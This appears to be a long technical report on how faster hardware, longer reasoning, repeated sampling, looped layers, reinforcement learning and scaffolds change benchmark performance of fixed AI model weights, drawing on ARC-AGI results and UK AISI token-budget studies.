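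They also include mathematical questions, because the arithmetic in a school problem resembles the evaluation of a circuit. This evidence is weaker, since a typical school problem takes only a handful of steps and a classification that concerns ever longer inputs hardly applies to it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a problem may be serial in the worst case while most instances people meet have a shortcut, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

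Few real tasks are entirely serial. Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967, gives the benefit of extra processors when a share s of the work must happen in sequence. With p processors, the whole job runs

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/p)

times faster. If a tenth of the work is serial, 100 processors make the job about 9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 10 times faster. Making every processor twice as fast would still halve the time.

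Liu and colleagues therefore call for chips that complete each step sooner, as well as chips that do more at once. They mention the large chips made by Cerebras, whose hardware runs the faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for their fast built-in memory. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, a 2025 paper, describes a model designed to work through its data in sequence. It concludes that on current hardware, which suits parallel work, developers can do little to shorten the model's running time beyond trimming overheads.

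Extra sequential steps do not always add useful depth. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and some text, start from random noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that if one round stays within TC0, so does the whole process, however many rounds it runs. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output whose complexity does not grow. Consistent with this result, they cite an experiment in which a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. Faster hardware would let an operator run more rounds of such a model, but this would have little effect on the problems it could solve.

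### Models that repeat a block of layers

A developer can also design a transformer to run some of its layers several times per token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers convert the input into an internal form, a block of four layers processes it r times, and two more layers produce the probabilities for the next token. On every loop, the block receives both the converted input and its own previous result. With r loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4r + 2 layers.

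The repeated block has about 1.5 billion weights, the layers around it have about another 1.5 billion, and the rest are in the table that represents tokens as numbers. The computation per token, excluding that table, is as follows.

| Loops | Effective layers | Uses of a weight per token | Approximate FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| 8 | 36 | 13.5 billion | 27 billion |
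| 32 | 132 | 49.5 billion | 99 billion |
| 64 | 260 | 97.5 billion | 195 billion |

During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32, so that the finished model would work with different numbers of loops. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more loops, up to roughly the computation of an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. The gains stopped after fewer loops on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science questions, than on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model is designed so that its internal result tends to settle as the loops continue, so further loops eventually change very little. Geiping and colleagues were able to do only one large training run and call the model a proof of concept.

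For a model like this, what one forward pass can do depends on both the weights and the number of loops, which the operator chooses. Loops run one after another, so each extra loop delays the next token, but faster hardware could let the operator run more loops without making users wait longer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a study of looped models, reports that in the standard arrangement the key-value cache also grows with the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues report that their model can share the cache between loops, and they expect looped models to need less memory than models that write long chains of thought.

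Press reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, uses a method of this kind. Hashim traces the claim to the news site The Information. The claim caused alarm because people can read a chain of thought but cannot easily read the numbers that pass between layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His statement, as translated in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, neither confirms nor denies that Astra repeats layers. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from his statement that Astra uses three or four loops.

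If Astra does repeat layers, the effect of faster chips depends on whether the number of loops can change after training. If the number is fixed, Astra would behave like an ordinary model with more layers, and faster chips would only finish each pass sooner. Raschka says that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that they do not by themselves stop a model from writing out its reasoning for people to read.

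### What the theorems leave to training

The limits on a single pass apply to every possible set of weights. The positive results are much weaker, because they show only that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues proved theirs by storing a description of the circuit in the numbers that encode each token's position. Their definition also allows different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise designed, rather than trained, a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Neither proof shows that training on ordinary text will produce such weights.

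Even in the five-object experiment, the researchers designed the chains of thought by hand and trained the models to produce them. The results therefore show that a small transformer can learn the method when taught, but not that it would discover it on its own. A trained model that has never learned to track the arrangement could write a million tokens about the swaps without getting closer to the answer.

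The proofs also assume that every written step is correct. If a model gets each swap right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete a thousand swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. With 99.99% accuracy per swap, that rises to about 90%. Faster hardware gives the model time to go over the list again, which helps if training has taught it to notice and correct its mistakes, but it doesn't make any single step more accurate.

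## The same model tried many times or allowed to reason longer

A model that goes wrong halfway through a long task can start again. Its next attempt will usually differ because the software picks each token at random, according to probabilities computed with the model's weights. If an operator sets the software to always pick the most likely token, every attempt will be the same apart from differences caused by rounding. Faster chips allow more attempts per hour, and a larger cluster can run them all at once because no attempt has to wait for another.

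If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a hundred independent attempts will include at least one success about 87% of the time, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, it stays zero however many attempts the model makes.

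| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model's success rate per attempt is a tenth as high on one problem as on another, it needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of solving the harder problem. Going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 33% when the rate per attempt is 0.2%, but makes almost no difference when the rate is 20%.

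A model's average score does not show how much extra attempts will help. A model that scores 2% on a test might have a 2% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve one problem in fifty and never solve the others. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it would solve about 87% of them at least once in the first case and still 2% in the second.

### Up to 10,000 attempts at each problem

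In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on models now well behind the best. They ran two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, 10,000 times on each problem in four sets covering school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), formal proofs, and competitive programming (CodeContests). For a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which requires fixing real bugs in open-source software, they gave another open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 250 attempts at each bug, using the same scaffold throughout.

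"Large Language Monkeys" defines "coverage" as the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 27 attempts would have solved about 99% of them. But 44% remained unsolved after 250 attempts, so the chance of success must have varied greatly between problems, and for many it must have been at or near zero.

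Some very small models gained even more. Pythia-160M, with 160 million weights, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt per problem to 57% with 10,000, although some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. On CodeContests, however, the eight Pythia models solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, so no realistic hardware upgrade would have helped them there. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code.

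Within a family of models, the curves of coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts had similar shapes but different starting points. Each model therefore needed roughly the same multiple of attempts to get from one level of coverage to another. Multiplying the attempts has much the same effect on coverage as moving to a stronger model in the family.

Several attempts by one model can also cost less than a single attempt by another. With the same scaffold, five attempts per fault by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. For a fixed number of FLOP, the 8-billion-weight Llama had higher coverage than the larger Llama on both mathematics sets and on formal proofs, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests.

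### Picking out the correct answer

A hundred attempts with a 2% success rate produce, on average, two correct answers. Someone who picks one of the hundred at random still has a 2% chance of being right. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answers.

Some tasks have a reliable check, such as a proof checker for a formal proof or a set of tests for a repaired program. School mathematics problems have no such check for a user who does not know the answer. For these, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a second model scored highest, and combining the two. With the smaller Llama on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

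Voting cannot find a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts give the right answer and 30% give one particular wrong answer. More attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

Imperfect tests also limit the gains from repeated attempts. Suppose a test accepts every correct program but also 1% of wrong ones. With a 2% success rate, 100 attempts would yield about two correct programs that pass and one wrong one. With a 0.2% success rate, 1,000 attempts would again yield about two correct programs, but about ten wrong ones would also pass. A passing program would then be correct only about one time in six, and more attempts would not improve the odds. Real tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same solution, and that for 35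 of 122 CodeContests problems the tests failed solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers can also raise the success rate of each attempt by training the model further. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like that in the successful attempts. The effect can resemble that of a hardware upgrade, although training changes the model's weights. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 20%, nine attempts are about as likely to include a success as a hundred were before. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do with enough attempts.

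Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the gain from reinforcement learning is in reliability. They compared open models before and after this training by their pass@k, another name for coverage after k attempts. On mathematics tests, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights could solve about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images.

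Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt, while the trained model has a 50% chance on one and no chance on the other. With one attempt, the base model averages 5% and the trained model 25%. With a hundred attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

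A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found that the base model already gave a high probability to the text the trained model wrote, though that analysis covered only two problems.

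Their result does not apply to all further training. Distillation trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, and the distilled model they tested had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts they plotted. They also left open whether models trained with much more reinforcement learning would overtake their base models.

The best-known reply is a 2025 paper on ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes ProRL as extending what a model can solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model does poorly. It adds that evidence for new abilities often comes from training on large mixtures of data, which makes it hard to see what a model has learned, so its experiment used a single family of puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of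 the test puzzles in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it reached 100% on the test puzzles.

Even 12,800 failures do not prove that the success rate was zero. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a run of failures that long would happen more than a quarter of the time. But at that rate the original model would need about 46,000 attempts to have a 99% chance of solving any given puzzle, so most users could solve these puzzles only with the trained model.

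More recent work supports parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved after reinforcement learning but had got wrong before it when always choosing the most likely token. With random sampling, the model before reinforcement learning solved 23.5% of them on a single attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the task is to what the base model can already do.

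The dispute is partly about what "base" capability means. Reinforcement learning raises it if it means success on one attempt. But if it means everything the model can solve in many attempts, most of the trained models in Yue and colleagues' study had slightly less of it than before training. Faster hardware doesn't increase base capability in this broader sense either, and only makes more of it practical to use.

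The broader definition still needs a limit on k, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens completely at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They used values such as 128 and 1,024 because these are within practical resource limits. Those limits rise as computation gets cheaper, so hardware affects even this measure of what a fixed set of weights can do.

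### Longer reasoning and higher effort

A model can also continue the same chain of thought rather than start again, which gives it more sequential steps. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used during the test.

Three months later, OpenAI let the ARC Prize organisation test an early version of its successor, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the organisation's ARC-AGI benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% on a partly secret set of puzzles in the cheaper setting, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*,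 gives scores of 82.8% and 91.5% in the same two settings on 400 public puzzles. The cheaper run on the public set cost $6,677, or about $17 a puzzle. OpenAI had not yet set a price for the larger one.

Most of the extra compute in these results went to repeated sampling, although they are often cited as evidence for longer reasoning. The lower-compute setting used 6 samples per puzzle and the higher one used 1,024, or 171 times as many. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about 5 points on the partly secret set and about 4 on the public one. OpenAI had trained this version on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

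By 2026 the leading models were close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, which left little room for extra reasoning to improve their results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both its High and Max effort settings, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 88.3% at High and 90.4% at Max, although High solved a few public puzzles that Max failed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to reason.

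### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Scores can also fall when a model reasons longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to show this. In one, the model reads about an apple and an orange, then reads as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must say how many fruits there are. The correct answer is always two.

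With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With irrelevant computer code in place of the probabilities, accuracy fell to about 80%. The model's written reasoning showed it getting distracted, considering the simple answer, and then returning to the irrelevant details.

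Other models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the version with probabilities and improved with longer reasoning on the version with code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in a second experiment. In that experiment, the researchers let the model choose how long to reason, then ranked five answers to each question by length. This is weaker evidence than the Opus 4 result, because a model may write more when it is already confused, and Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

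Gema and colleagues found similar problems on two other kinds of task. When models had to predict a number from several facts, such as a student's grade, longer reasoning sometimes led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant facts. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Longer reasoning could also make the models lose focus on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, but accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests.

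Training may stop longer reasoning from reducing accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning sharply reduced the accuracy of an untrained model that answers questions about sound. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised needless reasoning reached 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens.

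Faster hardware need not make a model worse, because an operator can stop the reasoning at the length that works best and use the remaining time for other attempts. Results could get worse if software automatically extends the reasoning to fill whatever time the hardware makes available.

### Two scaffolds for GPT-6 Astra

The newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions taken with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features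 to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long records.

ARC Prize ran both at six effort settings. The costs, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, are for a whole run, not for one game.

| Effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
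| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, Max and High. With both harnesses at Max effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Extra compute cannot explain this difference. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

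OpenAI had explained two months earlier how a scaffold could do this, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also showed a gain.

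Faster chips would have finished the Standard runs sooner, but they would not have restored the deleted reasoning. They might have made a higher effort setting practical, but effort is a poor measure of compute here. In the Standard harness, going from Medium to Max raised Astra's score by 24 points and cut the cost by 46%, probably because a model that plans better needs fewer moves. Low effort also scored lower than none, which is hard to explain by the amount of reasoning alone.

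A scaffold can also shift work from the model to other software. In a third harness, Astra could run code and wrote search programs for individual games, including one to find a path through a maze. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Comparisons between models are misleading when the scaffold also changes. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts that developers may use different settings if those settings are general-purpose, available to every customer, and not designed for the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledges "a potential parity issue" but considers it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings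 and the cost.

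## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger token budgets

ARC Prize varied the scaffold and the effort setting in its tests of Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, instead kept one simple scaffold and gave models far more tokens than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports the results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment used five of the benchmarks to test three models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Both companies have since released stronger models, but three generations from each are enough to compare how older and newer models use extra tokens.

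TerminalBench tests work on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench tests answers in medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. AISI added results it had already collected on 71 hacking exercises and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

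The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, with 50 million on the hacking exercises. Both input and output tokens counted, so text counted again each time a model reread it on a later turn. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with the model's own summary of them, so the model could keep working on attempts too long for it to take in at once.

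A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In one condition, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended with the first correct one. In the other, it received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer. McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts per task in each condition, except on the two hacking benchmarks, where the models always had feedback. In the main experiment, a second model ended an attempt early if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

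### How the curves count success

For each attempt i, let s_i be the credit it finally earns: 1 if any of its answers was right, and 0 otherwise. Let κ_i be the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that credit. At a budget of t tokens, the attempt's curve is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The capability curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two never succeed. The curve is then 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

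A curve defined in this way cannot fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The curve would therefore not show the kind of decline that Gema and colleagues found with longer reasoning. The results for every smaller budget also come from one long run. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, points out that a model might have worked differently if it had known its budget was smaller.

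AISI announced a follow-up paper on breaking these curves down by task, apparently the one by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues that appeared at ICML in 2026. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that the number of tokens needed for any one task varies little on a logarithmic scale. The curve for a single task is therefore S-shaped, rising from near failure to near its highest level over a fairly short range of budgets. Different tasks rise at different budgets, so averaging their curves produces a smooth line. This supports the idea that doubling the budget helps mainly by bringing a few more tasks within reach.

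### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each tested budget with the largest one in common use. The gap between the two budgets varies greatly, so the last column below divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
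| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little because the token budget grew by only 37%. The gain per tenfold increase in tokens was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. HealthBench is the exception, since over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can keep searching, revise its work or check it with tools. They add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

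The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as large as the average gains, so some models gained far more than others. The study used only the 12 public FrontierMath problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain is about one and a half problems. Some of those problems may also have been in newer models' training data.

AISI's own summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, gives much larger figures for software. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The figures differ mainly because the summary starts from a smaller budget. TerminalBench's official time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and McFadyen and colleagues put the equivalent budgets at about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens. They measured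 the gain from the top of that range, whereas the summary starts near the bottom.

The 25% also appears to be a relative increase, not a rise in percentage points. AISI gives a figure of 22% for mathematics and academic questions, which is about twice the percentage-point gain in the paper. A rise from 50% to 62.5%, for example, would be a gain of 12.5 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms.

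A benchmark's usual budget is only a convention, and the same model can score higher or lower depending on the budget chosen. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of TerminalBench, calls any fixed budget an arbitrary operating point. It attributes most of the gap it found between two scaffolds to the slower one running out of time.

For a hardware upgrade, time limits matter more than token limits. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write new tasks for training other models, ran the agent Kimi K3 with limits of 45 and 180 minutes. Its score rose from 0.184 with the shorter limit to 0.541 with the longer one. On tasks based on TerminalBench, its weakest group at 45 minutes, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. Hardware four times as fast should bring a similar gain within 45 minutes if the agent spends most of its time generating text rather than waiting for other programs.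 The experiment covered one model and 24 original tasks, and the two runs differed in a few other ways.

Other studies find less benefit from spending more. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with both money and tokens. But on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a 2026 study of coding agents, higher token use was not associated with higher success. However, agents use more tokens on problems they find hard, so long runs will often fail even if a larger budget improves the results.

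### Feedback and repeated answers

Letting the model answer repeatedly raised its success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. People who ask expert questions usually can't tell the model whether its answer is right.

Even the gain of 9.3 points is more than a user would get, because an attempt earned credit if any of its answers was right, and the user would not know which one was. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last answer. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one, but did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept the correct solutions they found.

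Many attempts also ended with most of their budget unused. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of the attempts without feedback stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of them used all their tokens. Faster chips would have brought the attempts that stopped early to the same answer sooner. To improve that answer, the operator would need a scaffold that made the model try something different.

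One such approach is to start the task again from scratch. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that each had a tenth of the token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The short attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

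One long attempt may lose this advantage at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their work kept improving throughout, and several at first beat the study's reference rate for independent attempts, 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. (The simple model that Christiano suggested for Hex also gives 400 points for ten times as many draws.) But by the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate on average.

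### Newer weights and the same extra tokens

McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models gained clearly more than older ones on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. Release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks compared. AISI's general claim that newer models benefit more from extra compute is therefore well supported for some kinds of work but only weakly for others.

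In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, found no consistent trend in the gain per token. Newer models score higher at a given budget and keep improving up to larger budgets before levelling off. Larger models gain more per token than smaller ones on harder and longer tasks, and less on easier ones. This may explain part of the disagreement, since newer models would pull ahead on a benchmark with many hard tasks but not on an easier one.

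McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into three parts. "Reach" is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. "Reliability" is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and "efficiency" is how few output tokens it needs for them.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks (The Last Ones is a single task, so they left it out). They estimate that, from the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking exercises, 25 on TerminalBench and only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

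Efficiency improved on four of the six. On the 27 hacking exercises that every model could solve, the newest model needed an estimated 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest. On the shared TerminalBench tasks, it needed about 39% fewer. Moving to the newer model would give a user the same benefit on these tasks as faster chips, but the newer model also solves tasks that the older ones could not solve with any budget in the study.

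AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark, and says the full analysis is forthcoming. An operator who replaces an old model could therefore lose some abilities that they would keep by running it on faster chips instead.

The weights thus affect how much a system gains from faster hardware. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the goal, so doubling its speed would have helped little. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) more recently tested agents on designing the physical layout of electronic circuits. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Using three times as many tokens did not make up for the difference in weights. A smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts,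 and faster hardware might have helped it finish some of them.

### Tokens needed for longer tasks

AISI also compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking exercises. The number of tokens rose roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)^a,

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

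AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the exponent implies. With a equal to 1, a task 60 times as long needs 60 times the tokens. If a one-minute task took 50,000 tokens, an hour would take 3 million and a 40-hour week 120 million. AISI's larger figures may describe typical runs rather than the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

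A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would have failed.

Attempts with large token budgets can be inexpensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after between 10 and 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The study also measured cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It was high at small budgets, where few attempts succeeded, and rose again at very large ones, where failing attempts kept using tokens. If new chips halved the price of a token, they would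 halve the cost per success at every token budget, but the budget with the lowest cost per success would stay the same.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, allows much larger token budgets. The model must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output in hidden tests. METR announced preliminary results in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. Epoch AI set no time limit and allowed up to 1 billion tokens per attempt, with a different amount for the largest of the 25 programs.

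The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. One of the model's successful runs took 14 hours and cost $251, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Epoch AI and METR estimate that the same job would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. Some of the original programs were probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI cannot rule out that memorisation helped, though models also rebuilt programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

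Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, so a run of that length would now count as a failure. On hardware three times as fast, the same run would take a little over six days if nearly all the time was spent generating text. The same weights could then score higher on the same benchmark.

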